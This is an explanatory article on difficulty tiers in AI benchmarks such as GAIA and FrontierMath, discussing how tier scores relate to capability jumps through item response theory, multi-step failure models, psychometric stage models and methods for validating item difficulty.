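# Difficulty tiers in AI benchmarks and what they show about capability jumps

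## What difficulty tiers are and what they are meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks sort their questions into difficulty tiers, under names such as easy, medium and hard or simply as numbered levels. Tiers help readers see where a system begins to fail, and some benchmark makers attach a stronger claim to them. GAIA, a test of general AI assistants from 2023, has three levels. According to Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the public table of results, level 1 should be "breakable by very good LLMs" while level 3 should "indicate a strong jump in model capabilities". (LLMs, or large language models, are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

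The same wording appears in Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* and in *GAIA Benchmark*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs AI systems on public tests. Among other things, it leaves open how much of level 3 a system has to solve and what kind of jump its success would show. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the test, claims that a system that solved the benchmark as a whole would mark a milestone in AI research. At that time, GPT-4 with tools solved at most 30% of level 1 and nothing in level 3. The leaderboard's top entry of June 2026 solved 87.76% of level 3. If the leaderboard's description is right, there was a strong jump in capability between these two results.

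### The basic terms

An item is one question or task, and a tier is a group of items that the benchmark's makers label as similar in difficulty. The GAIA benchmark has 466 items and calls its tiers levels. In one level 1 item, the system has to find how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. A system's solve rate is the share of a set of items that it answers correctly, normally with one attempt at each.

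A solve rate is an average, so it depends on which items the benchmark includes as well as on the system. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that do equally well on easy questions but differ widely on hard ones. They will score nearly the same on a benchmark made up mostly of easy questions. A model can also improve considerably over a range of difficulty where the benchmark has no items, and its score will barely change. In eight of the 25 benchmarks the paper examined, the longest such gap covered at least a tenth of the difficulty range; GAIA's covered about a twentieth. Separate scores for each tier can show differences on hard items that an overall average can hide, but they cannot measure improvement at difficulties where the benchmark has no items.

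The solve rate also depends on the number of attempts, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers write pass@1 for the solve rate on a single attempt, and pass@k for the share of items that a system solves at least once in k attempts. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report by the research organisation Epoch AI on the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight distinct problems in total, so its score rose from 13% at pass@1 to 17% at pass@2 with no change in the model.

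The two runs also differed in their scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a budget of attempts or text. One run used the ordinary web application and the other used Epoch AI's own scaffold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes such a scaffold. The model can write and run Python code and use up to one million tokens (fragments of words) per problem, but it must submit an answer once it has used 660,000.

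A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the variation expected from chance, and finds saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. When the top models are just as hard to tell apart but score far below the maximum, Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation. Both can occur in one benchmark with tiers, because models may score near the maximum on the bottom tier and near zero on the top tier. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 model entries that scored between 8.5% and 83.1% on easy programming contest problems. All 20 scored 0% on the hard problems, so the hard tier gave no information about which model was better.

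### Four ways of building tiers

GAIA sets its levels roughly by how many steps and tools the question writers recorded using to answer their own questions. Level 1 questions generally need no more than five steps and one tool, while level 3 questions can need arbitrarily long sequences of actions. Mialon and colleagues stress that these are not strict rules, and a question with fewer than ten steps can still be level 3 if it involves complicated web navigation. The counts describe how a person reached the answer, and an AI system may take another route, for instance because it has memorised a fact that the person had to look up.

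FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, relies on expert judgement to rate difficulty. Its four tiers run from undergraduate problems to research-level mathematics (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*), and mathematicians review each problem and assess its difficulty rating (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, gives more detail in an account reported by the blog Second Thoughts in *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back*. Experts rate the background knowledge a problem requires, the hours an expert would need to find the key ideas (creativity), and the hours it would then take to compute the answer (execution). These ratings can reflect the need for insight, which a count of steps misses, but they are still estimates of how long the work would take.

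Other benchmark makers base difficulty on the results of people who attempted the problems. In LiveCodeBench Pro, a problem's rating equals the contest rating of a person who would have a 50% chance of solving it. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy and those above 3,000 as hard. *Cybench* (2024), a test of cybersecurity skills, uses the time that human teams needed in competitions, which was 24 hours and 54 minutes for its hardest task. These measures are more reliable than an expert's guess, but they still measure how difficult a problem is for people.

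A few benchmarks set their tiers from model results alone. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how models handle long documents, sorts items by which models failed on them, and labels an item "extreme" if at most one of five strong models got it right. The tiers are therefore guaranteed to reflect what is hard for AI systems, or at least for the systems used in the sorting. But the label doesn't show what an item requires, so if a later model solves many extreme items, we can tell from the tier that it has overtaken those five models but not how.

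### Three meanings of "capability jump"

In the simplest sense, a jump is a large rise in score between two models. Second Thoughts reports that the best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 25% when OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Measuring such a rise requires no theory of ability. But how large it looks depends on how difficult the benchmark's makers made its items, and it may be no larger than people had reason to expect.

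A stricter sense compares the gain with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, a study of the history of technology, defined a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would predict. It classed a discontinuity as moderate if it packed 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate into one occasion, and as large if it exceeded that. Epoch AI has looked for a gentler kind of break in four measures of AI capability, by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a straight line from 2023 onward. On one of them, an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. This kind of change is a break in trend but not a sudden step,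 since each later model may score exactly what the steeper line predicts.

Both kinds of break require an existing trend, and top tiers often lack one. If every earlier model scored 0%, the previous rate of measured progress is zero, and solving even one item would count as infinitely many years of progress at that rate. The arithmetic is correct but useless, because models may have been getting closer to a solution for years without raising the score.

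People also use "jump" for a new kind of ability, something earlier models could not do at all rather than something they did less reliably. Scores are poor evidence for this kind of jump. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by the developer xAI, covers competition problems on which Grok 4 scored 88% against a previous best of 85%. In one problem, the task is to find where, in a certain quadrant, a parabola crosses a copy of itself rotated by 60 degrees about the origin. Grok 4 and other leading models write out the equation of the rotated curve, substitute one equation into the other and solve the resulting fourth-degree equation. A clever human notices that the rotation has the same effect here as a reflection, so it is enough to intersect the original curve with a straight line. Both methods earn the same mark, so the score does not show which one was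 used. Epoch AI attributed Grok 4's gain to longer calculations and fewer slips, and could do so only by reading the solutions. Reading solutions may also reveal a new ability before it affects the headline score.

GAIA's phrase "a strong jump" fits all three meanings, but evidence for one does not establish the others. A model may gain 30 points on a top tier and still be following the existing trend, or it may beat the trend by doing familiar things more reliably.

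### From a tier score to a jump

The inference from a high score on the top tier to a jump in capability rests on four assumptions, and the evidence from any benchmark has to be judged against them:

- the items are sound;
- the tiers are ordered by difficulty for AI systems as well as for people;
- the top tier needs something that the lower tiers do not;
- the test conditions stayed the same.

The claim that a model has become better at solving these items requires only sound items and constant conditions. A claim of a break in trend requires both to hold over the whole period used to establish the trend. The claim that a top tier reveals a new kind of ability requires all four requirements to be met.

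It is hard to ensure that a benchmark's questions and answers are correct. For GAIA, two further people answered every question independently, and only 68% of the questions passed without correction or removal. On FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues reported in 2024 that second reviews of a sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. By June 2026, Epoch AI had addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key keeps scores down however able the model is, and correcting it can raise them from one day to the next, which would look like a jump in capability on a chart of scores over time.

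Mialon and colleagues themselves point out that tasks which are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for AI. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) labels 406 test items on Indian financial regulation easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps, but only three of the twelve models tested did steadily worse from easy to hard. The paper treats this as evidence about its labels, not about the models. On GAIA, one entry on the Princeton leaderboard shows OpenAI's o4-mini solving 51% of level 2 tasks and 54% of level 3 tasks. When tiers are out of order like this, success on the top tier may not show any more capability than success on the one below.

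GAIA's claim depends mostly on the idea that the top tier requires something the lower tiers do not. Zheng and colleagues assert this for programming, where hard problems usually require a non-obvious derivation or "deductive leap". It is less clear for GAIA, whose level 3 requires longer sequences of actions and more tools. A system might manage those simply by making fewer mistakes at things it could already do. Even when experts design a tier to require insight, models may solve its problems without it. Second Thoughts quotes Glazer as saying of the early FrontierMath results that most Tier 3 "solutions" came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". The post expresses uncertainty about exactly what Glazer meant, and the remark is one expert's impression of a small number of solutions. Still, it is a direct warning against inferring an ability from a tier's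 name.

Test conditions can change a score as much as a new generation of models does. The Princeton leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4 at 57.58% on GAIA in one entry and 30.30% in another, and on level 1 alone the two entries score 66% and 34%. A single tool can make a hard item easy. Epoch AI cites a 2025 competition problem about counting triples of whole numbers, which no model at the time had solved without running code but which a short Python script solves easily. GAIA's own record also mixes conditions. In 2023 the researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question and averaged over three runs where they could. The leaderboard lists only the best run, and its top entry of June 2026 combines four different models. The rise on level 3 from zero to 87.76% therefore compares a chatbot with a few plugins to an assembled system, and the two figures alone don't show how much of the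 rise came from better models and how much from everything built around them.

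## What steady progress and a sudden jump would each look like in tier scores

A break in trend on the top tier is hard to recognise by eye, because a system that improves steadily can score near zero on a hard tier for a long time before its score rises quickly. Two simple mathematical models show how this happens. One compares the system's ability with an item's difficulty, and the other counts the steps at which the system could fail.

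### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for tests of people. They estimate how able the test-takers are and how difficult the items are from the same record of right and wrong answers. Ability is latent in these models, which means that researchers infer it from the answers and never observe it directly. The simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts ability and difficulty on a common scale and makes the chance of success depend only on the distance between them:

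chance of solving an item = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

This is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty, an S-shaped curve. It gives a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose a benchmark has three tiers, with items of difficulty 0, 2 and 4. A system of ability 0 solves about 50% of the bottom tier, 12% of the middle tier and 2% of the top tier. At ability 2 the solve rates are 88%, 50% and 12%, and at ability 4 they are 98%, 88% and 50%. Ability rose by two units each time, but the top tier gained 10 points from the first rise and 38 from the second. This is because a small gain in ability adds about 14 times as many points near a score of 50% as it does near 2%. Steady growth in ability therefore raises the tier scores one after another, and each score in turn seems to jump and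 then level out.

The steepness of the climb also depends on the items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted a version of the model with a second item parameter, called discrimination, to the results of 102 language models on six public benchmarks. Discrimination multiplies the distance between ability and difficulty. When it equals 1, as in the example above, a system must gain about six units of ability to go from a 5% to a 95% chance of solving an item. When it equals 3, two units are enough. The score on a tier full of steep items of about equal difficulty would rise abruptly even if ability grew evenly. If the items varied widely in difficulty, the tier's score would rise more slowly than the success rate on any one of them.

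The logistic model assumes that a single ability explains success on every item, and that once we know this ability, the result on one item doesn't help us predict the result on another. Real benchmarks fit these assumptions only approximately. Hofmann and colleagues found that a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than either a single scale for all six or models with several abilities. The one-parameter model also doesn't account for lucky guesses, so it describes multiple-choice tests poorly, because a system that knows nothing still gets some answers right. It suits tests like FrontierMath, whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions.

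"Steady" here means that ability rises by equal amounts on this scale. A different scale could stretch one part of the range and squeeze another, so the same progress might not look steady on it.

### Tasks made of many steps

The logistic model doesn't explain why a hard item is hard. On GAIA, where level 3 can require long sequences of actions, one obvious reason is that a long task offers more chances to fail. Suppose a task has k steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with chance p regardless of what happened before. The chance of completing the whole task is then p^k.

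When p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.90, a system completes 59% of 5-step tasks and only 4% of 30-step tasks. When p is 0.99, it completes 95% and 74%. The large rise on the 30-step tasks comes entirely from cutting the error rate from one step in ten to one in a hundred. If the benchmark gave credit for each correct step, the score would rise only from 90% to 99%. Researchers have run experiments on how far all-or-nothing scoring creates apparent jumps.

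The formula can also give the longest task that a system completes at a chosen success rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it this way to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can bring large gains in task length once accuracy is already high. For a success rate of 50%, the length is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of p, which is about 7 steps when p is 0.90, 69 when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999. Each tenfold cut in errors lets the system complete tasks about ten times longer, so progress that looks negligible on short tasks may matter a great deal on long ones.

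All this rests on the strong assumptions that the steps are independent and equally reliable and that the system never recovers from an error. If a system with p at 0.90 notices and repairs half of its errors, only 5% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success on 30-step tasks rises from 4% to 21%, even though it is no more likely to get a step right the first time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a model in which an error can contaminate a run, which can later recover, and finds that long-run success depends mainly on how often the system detects errors and recovers from them.

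Dependence between steps can push the success rate above or below p^k. One mistake may make further mistakes more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of a tool-use test in which a call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from the usual course if the previous call had done so. Clustered errors do further damage to runs that have already gone wrong, but for the same average accuracy per step, they leave more runs with no errors at all. In the extreme case, a system with 90% average accuracy could get every step wrong in one run out of ten and every step right in the other nine, completing 90% of tasks of any length.

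*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test in which AI systems make chains of dependent requests to software services, shows how far off the simple formula can be. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual segments when it attempted them separately. If segments failed independently, it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final result and the earlier results that later steps depend on, so some errors don't affect the score. The paper attributes the rest to genuine competence. It suggests that longer chains fail more often because they are more likely to contain the particular segment that breaks the run, which would mean that adding steps lowers the success rate mainly when one of them is difficult.

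Another version of the step model replaces steps with time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an AI system faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. Success then declines exponentially with task length, and each system has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of the half-life. Ord was explaining data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which found that the 80% lengths were only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% lengths. Both lengths come from fitted curves, but the difference suggests that success falls off earlier, and then more gradually, than a constant risk would imply.

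Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that scores across many tasks cannot establish this, because the tasks themselves differ. A system might have a 99% chance of success at each step of half its tasks and an 80% chance at each step of the other half. It would then complete the first ten steps in 51% of tasks and the first twenty in 41%. The risk would appear to fall sharply after step ten because the system had already failed most of the harder tasks, even though the risk never changed within any task. Tier scores have the same weakness, since a drop from one tier to the next may come from extra steps or from harder steps. Telling these apart requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

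### Three changes that look alike on the top tier

In the earlier example, a system scores 50%, 12% and 2% on benchmark tiers of difficulty 0, 2 and 4. The table shows three ways its top-tier score could rise to 50%.

| | Bottom tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 12% | 2% |
| Steady growth, halfway | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| Steady growth, completed | 98% | 88% | 50% |
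| Leap in general ability | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Leap confined to the top tier | 50% | 12% | 50% |

The top-tier score rises from 2% to 50% in every case, so the lower-tier scores are needed to identify a leap confined to the top tier. Such a leap stands out because a system with one general ability cannot do better on difficult items than on easier ones, except by chance. A result of 50%, 12% and 50% across the three tiers therefore means that this simple picture is wrong in some way. The scores cannot show whether the system acquired a skill or tool that only the top tier calls for, the answers leaked into its training data, or the top tier was never the hardest one for AI systems.

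Final tier scores, however detailed, cannot distinguish steady growth from a leap in general ability, because both end at the same level. Release dates can help by showing how fast ability grew. If earlier systems gained two units of ability in two years, a new system that gained four in two months would break the trend, while one that gained four in four years would continue it. But release dates are only a rough record of progress. A developer that improves its systems every week but releases one a year will show yearly jumps on the chart, even though its progress was gradual.

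Data on compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, can show whether progress jumped relative to resources as well as over time. If a developer uses a hundred times as much compute as before and gets the gain that the earlier relationship between compute and ability predicts, progress has jumped in calendar time but followed the trend in resources. Scores from more models also help, especially smaller versions of the same system or copies saved at intervals during training. If some of them score about 88%, 50% and 12%, then ability passed through the middle of the range on its way up, even if no released system did.

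Most real results will be less tidy than the table. We can estimate a system's ability from the lower tiers, use that to predict its top-tier score, and see how far the actual score exceeds the prediction. A system that solves 88% of the bottom tier and 50% of the middle tier has an ability of about 2, so we should expect it to solve 12% of the top tier. If it solves 50% of the top tier instead, we need to explain the extra 38 points.

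This check becomes less reliable as scores on the lower tiers approach 100%. In the example, a bottom-tier score of 98% implies a top-tier score of about 47%, while 99% implies about 64%. A single faulty item could easily change the bottom-tier score by one point, which would move the prediction by 17 points. In real benchmarks, the tier difficulties are also estimates and contain errors.

A surplus can also appear without a new skill. Suppose the tiers consist of 5-step and 30-step tasks, and accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%. The score on the short tasks rises from 59% to 95%, a gain of 2.6 units of ability in the logistic model. Adding the same gain to the starting score of 4% on the long tasks predicts 37%, but the step model gives 74%. An analyst who relied on the logistic model would find a surplus of 37 points on the top tier and might well call it a leap, even though the system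 had only become more accurate at each step.

### Ordered answers and leaps between stages

Long before AI benchmarks existed, psychologists faced a similar problem in working out whether children develop gradually or in stages. One starting point was a pattern that Louis Guttman described in 1944, in work excerpted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal* (1998). If everyone who solves an item has also solved all the easier ones, the correct answers form a triangle in a table that sorts items from easy to hard and people from weak to strong. Guttman showed that this pattern is necessary and sufficient for right-or-wrong answers to be "expressible as simple functions of a single quantitative variable".

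On an ideal Guttman scale, a system that solved one level 3 item would also have solved every item in levels 1 and 2. The Rasch model makes this order likely but not certain. At ability 2, a system has a 1.4% chance of failing a given item of difficulty 0 and solving a given item of difficulty 4, so a few reversals in a long list of results are normal. In the case of the confined leap (50%, 12%, 50%), the system would solve the top-tier item and fail the middle-tier item in about 44% of pairs, and would do the expected opposite in only 6%. Counting such pairs requires the results for each item, which tier averages don't contain.

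Researchers often measure how closely answers follow this order with the coefficient of reproducibility, which is one minus the share of answers that are errors. An answer is an error if the person fails an item they should have solved under the pattern, or solves one they should have failed. By convention, a good scale reaches at least 0.90. But Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, found in simulations that the coefficient depends on how widely the items and the test-takers are spread, and hardly at all on how many there are. A leaderboard that mixes very weak and very strong AI systems could therefore reach 0.90 because of that spread alone. Linacre concluded that such coefficients are of little use for judging data quality.

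Even a perfect order would not show that ability had jumped. Steady growth also produces ordered answers if the chance of answering each item correctly rises steeply enough with ability, because the system then masters the items one by one. Bond (1996), in *Piaget and Measurement*, applied the Rasch model to Jean Piaget's theory that children pass through distinct stages from concrete to abstract thinking. Distinct leaps would produce Guttman patterns, but the patterns would not show how large the leaps were, so Bond needed a continuous scale to compare the leaps with the development between them. The answers were strongly ordered and largely agreed with Piaget's stages. However, some items from one stage were as hard as items from the next, which suggested that there was no clear break at that point. Either the theory or the classification of the items needed revision, and an overlap between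 two tiers of a benchmark raises the same two possibilities.

Mark Wilson published a model in 1989 that looks for leaps more directly. He called it Saltus, Latin for "leap". As *The Saltus Model* (2004) explains, it assumes that the test-takers belong to different levels of development, and that moving up a level changes how difficult certain sets of items are relative to the rest. The logistic formula gains one term:

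chance of solving an item = logistic(ability − difficulty + shift)

The shift depends on the person's level and on the set of items. Ordinary growth, however fast, raises ability and so improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every item, while a leap between levels improves them more on some sets than on others. In the three-tier example, a system that stays at ability 0 but gains a shift of 4 on the top tier would score 50%, 12% and 50%, as in the table's confined leap.

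The analyst specifies which items might behave differently, but doesn't need to know in advance which level each person has reached. The procedure then estimates the average and spread of ability at each level, the share of people in it and the size of the shifts. It also estimates each person's probability of belonging to each level, and some people may be almost equally likely to belong to either of two levels. Shifts can be negative. In one analysis, certain items were harder for the more able group because their greater knowledge led them to a wrong strategy. *Marginal maximum likelihood estimation for a psychometric model of discontinuous development* (Mislevy and Wilson, 1996) also allows for reversals, in which the chance of success on some tasks falls as people develop. A benchmark that averages all its items could hide both the leap and the reversal.

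Researchers could fit a Saltus model to AI systems, but they would need results on individual items from many systems. The standard version also assumes that the test-takers at each level are a random sample from a population with normally distributed ability, whereas AI systems come from a small number of developers and often share data, methods or even parts of the same model. A large shift would still not reveal its cause, because leaked answers could produce the same shift as a new way of reasoning.

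van der Maas and Molenaar (1992) took another route and applied catastrophe theory, the mathematics of abrupt changes under smoothly changing conditions, to cognitive development. One of their examples of a well-defined discontinuity is boiling water. The heat can rise evenly while the water changes abruptly from liquid to gas, so a smooth increase in compute does not rule out a real leap in what an AI system can do. Catastrophe theory also supplies a list of signs, or flags, that accompany such transitions. One of them is a gap in the middle, with many cases at a low value, many at a high value and few in between. On a benchmark, this would mean that closely spaced versions of a system scored either very low or very high on the top tier. The absence of versions in the middle would be informative only if developers had tested enough of them to make a gap surprising.

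### When a system solves only the easiest tier

At least four things can cause a system to succeed on the bottom tier and fail on every tier above it, a pattern that may look like a hard limit. These causes imply very different expectations for the next system.

A system's ability may lie just below the next tier. With difficulties 0 and 2, a system of ability 0 solves 50% of the bottom tier and 12% of the middle one. One more unit of ability would raise these scores to 73% and 27%, and a second would raise them to 88% and 50%. We should therefore see occasional successes on the middle tier already. A score of 88% on one tier and 2% on the next fits less well, because the tiers would have to be about six units apart. Such a sharp contrast suggests that the benchmark skips a wide range of difficulty, that success on its items rises unusually steeply with ability, or that something other than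 general ability is responsible.

Alternatively, the system may be able to do every part of the harder tasks, but not reliably enough to do them all in a row. The system that completes 4% of 30-step tasks has every skill they require. Given 20 independent attempts at each task, it would complete about 58% of them at least once. Repeated runs are an easy way to look for this kind of failure. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in the lower three tiers on a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. A substantial number of its single-run failures were on problems it could sometimes solve.

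Repeated attempts do not help when a system lacks a skill that the task requires. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, found that a single step that a model consistently gets wrong makes success statistically impossible, even if the model is very good at every other step. Taking the majority answer from several attempts does not help, because the attempts share the same mistake. A system can also lack a tool it needs. Epoch AI found 14 FrontierMath problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved, and it was the only system compared that had web search. Search is a likely explanation, but the comparison did not isolate its effect, which would require running the same system with and without it.

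A missing skill and a very unreliable one can be hard to tell apart. Epoch AI took ten problems that no model had solved in any run and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. But a system that gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time has only about a one in a thousand chance of solving the whole problem, and would need about 710 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. Such a system would usually fail all 100 attempts, even though it can, in some sense, solve the problem.

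Epoch AI would read the next system's gains as improved reliability if they come from problems that earlier systems had sometimes solved, and as a meaningful advance in capability if many come from problems that no system had ever solved. This is a sensible test, but it depends on how many times people ran the earlier systems. A problem that one of them would have solved on its fiftieth attempt looks new if people ran that system only ten times.

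The remaining explanation is that the harder tier has too few items. If a system's true solve rate is r, it fails all n items with probability (1 − r)^n, provided that the items are a random sample of their kind and the results are independent. Setting this probability to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest solve rate still reasonably compatible with a score of zero. The bound is about 22% for 0 of 12 items and about 7% for 0 of 41. Dividing three by the number of items approximates the bound, giving 25% and 7%.

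Small tiers can hide real progress for this reason. In the three-tier example, a system that rises from ability 0 to ability 2 increases its true solve rate on the top tier from 2% to 12%. If that tier had 12 items, the improved system would still have about a one in five chance of scoring zero. With 41 items, the chance would be about one in 200. A small tier can also show a jump between systems with the same true solve rate. Two systems that both have a true rate of 12% could score 0% and 25% on 12 items, since each has about a one in six chance of scoring 25% or more.

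Repeating the test on the same 12 items would average out the luck in individual attempts and give a better estimate of how often the system solves those items. It would not make the items more representative. If all 12 happened to require the same obscure fact, a thousand runs would show only that the system doesn't know it.

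## How the difficulty of tiers is validated

The three-tier example assumed difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. In a real benchmark, the tiers start as labels, and researchers have to check whether the items in a higher tier are harder, and for whom. They can ask experts, test people on the items, score what each item demands, or estimate difficulty from the answers of many AI models. These methods can disagree about whether the tiers are in the right order.

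### Expert ratings

Experts can rate an item before anyone has attempted it, so their judgement may be the only evidence available for a new top tier. Sun and colleagues name several benchmarks with expert difficulty ratings, including MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science that experts rated for difficulty afterwards.

An obvious check is whether two experts who work independently give the same ratings. Counting exact matches treats a confusion of easy with hard as no worse than a confusion of easy with medium, so researchers often use quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its distance:

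kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratically weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With three tiers, it counts a one-tier disagreement a quarter as much as a two-tier disagreement, so it can be fairly high even when experts often disagree by one tier. Suppose two experts each put a third of the items in each tier, and they differ by one tier on 40% of the items and never by two. The observed disagreement is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.33, and kappa is 1 − 0.10/0.33 = 0.70.

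High agreement among experts shows that the ratings don't depend much on who gave them, but the ratings can still be wrong if the experts share a mistaken assumption. For example, two mathematicians may both overrate the difficulty of a problem because it uses advanced concepts, even though anyone who knows the concepts could solve it in two lines. To catch such errors, researchers have to compare the ratings with actual results.

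*Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' difficulty ratings with the known levels of items from a college admission test in reading and writing. It tested the models on 217 items from a set of 1,443 multiple-choice items labelled easy, medium or hard. The best prompted model, GPT-4.1, chose the right level for 62% of the items, with a kappa of 0.578. ConvBERT, a small language model trained on labelled items, did slightly better, with a kappa of 0.625.

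More capable models did worse because they rated too many items as easy. GPT-5.4 put 57% of the hard items in the easy tier and fewer than 5% in the hard tier. GPT-5 reached a kappa of 0.410 with minimal reasoning but only 0.198 at its default setting, where it labelled no item as hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which a capable model fails to recognise what students find difficult. On a larger set of items, telling GPT-5 to answer as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433.

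GPT-5's default ratings still had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the true levels, where 1 means two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The model therefore kept part of the order even though it shifted the labels downwards. A rater can be useful for sorting items from easy to hard and still set the boundaries between tiers poorly.

### Results from people

Test developers usually validate the difficulty of new items by trying them out on people. In this field testing, as Wang and colleagues describe it, test-takers answer the new items alongside scored ones, and the developers use the results to accept, revise or reject each item. This can take several months or even a year. Field testing also checks the answer key, since an item is probably sound if several people independently arrive at the recorded answer. This is one reason GAIA's makers had other people answer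 their questions.

An item's success rate depends on the people who answer it as well as on its difficulty. Suppose people of ability 1 answer an item of difficulty 1, and people of ability 3 answer an item of difficulty 2. The logistic model gives success rates of 50% and 73%, so the harder item looks easier. This can easily happen when a benchmark's makers send their hardest questions only to specialists. The makers can correct for this if they know each group's ability, or if the groups also answer some of the same items.

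Solving time, which Kwa and colleagues used for software tasks, has a similar weakness. Suppose ten programmers each finish one task in about an hour, but only two finish another, in 40 minutes, and the other eight give up. An average over those who finished would rank the second task as easier. Solving times also depend on instructions and pay, since people may work differently for a speed bonus than for an accuracy bonus.

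Even a perfect measurement of human performance shows only that a tier is hard for a certain group of people, so its difficulty for AI systems needs separate evidence.

### Scoring what an item demands

Neither a success rate nor an overall rating shows why an item is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 18 rubrics for the demands an item can make, such as reasoning, knowledge of a field, or awareness of what one does and doesn't know. Each rubric describes low and high levels of a demand. The researchers had a language model use the rubrics to score items from 63 tasks, then compared the scores with the results of 15 language models. Predictions of which items a model would solve were more accurate when they used the demand scores than when they used only the items' text, especially on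 benchmarks the predictor had not seen before.

Rubrics are the most direct way to test whether a top tier needs something the lower tiers do not. If GAIA's level 3 tasks had higher rubric scores than level 2 tasks on the same few demands, success at level 3 would suggest that a system had more of an existing ability. The case for a new ability would be stronger if level 3 introduced a demand absent from level 2.

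There is also some evidence that demands predict difficulty for people. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yi and colleagues, who described 263 mathematics items from a college entrance examination by eight features, including the number of reasoning steps and calculation complexity. A statistical model using these features assigned 81% of the items to the correct tier out of three. GPT-4.1 achieved only 62% from the text of reading and writing items, but the difference in subject matter may explain much of the gap.

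Like GAIA's step counts, a rubric score may not reflect the route a system takes to an answer. When a language model assigns the scores, people also need to check them, because GPT-5.4 did poorly at estimating how many students would fail a problem. Models may do better with rubrics, since judging whether a problem needs several reasoning steps is a narrower task.

### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

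Researchers can estimate what is hard for AI systems by giving many of them the same items and fitting the logistic model to the results. For most of their 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues used 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave each model up to 32 attempts at each item. They wanted models with a wide range of ability because an item that every model solves, or that none does, provides little information. For GAIA and three other benchmarks that require AI agents, they used results from the Princeton leaderboard, with one attempt per item.

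Sun and colleagues prefer this to a simple failure rate because difficulty should reflect how capable the failing models are. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same case in *RIDE*, a project that rewrites mathematics problems to make them harder for AI models. They gave 2,000 problems to 35 models. Two problems had the same success rate, 37.14%, but estimated difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778, which the paper attributes to different models having solved them.

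That explanation cannot be quite right. In the one-parameter model, if every AI model attempts every item equally often, an item's estimated difficulty depends only on its total number of successes, so two items with equal totals must receive equal difficulties. Li and colleagues added the answers of 400 simulated test-takers to those of the 35 real models, and the difference must come from these added answers or from approximations in the fitting. Their own comparison supports this, because without the simulated answers, the estimated difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.3364 with the problems' official levels, compared with 0.3362 for plain failure rates.

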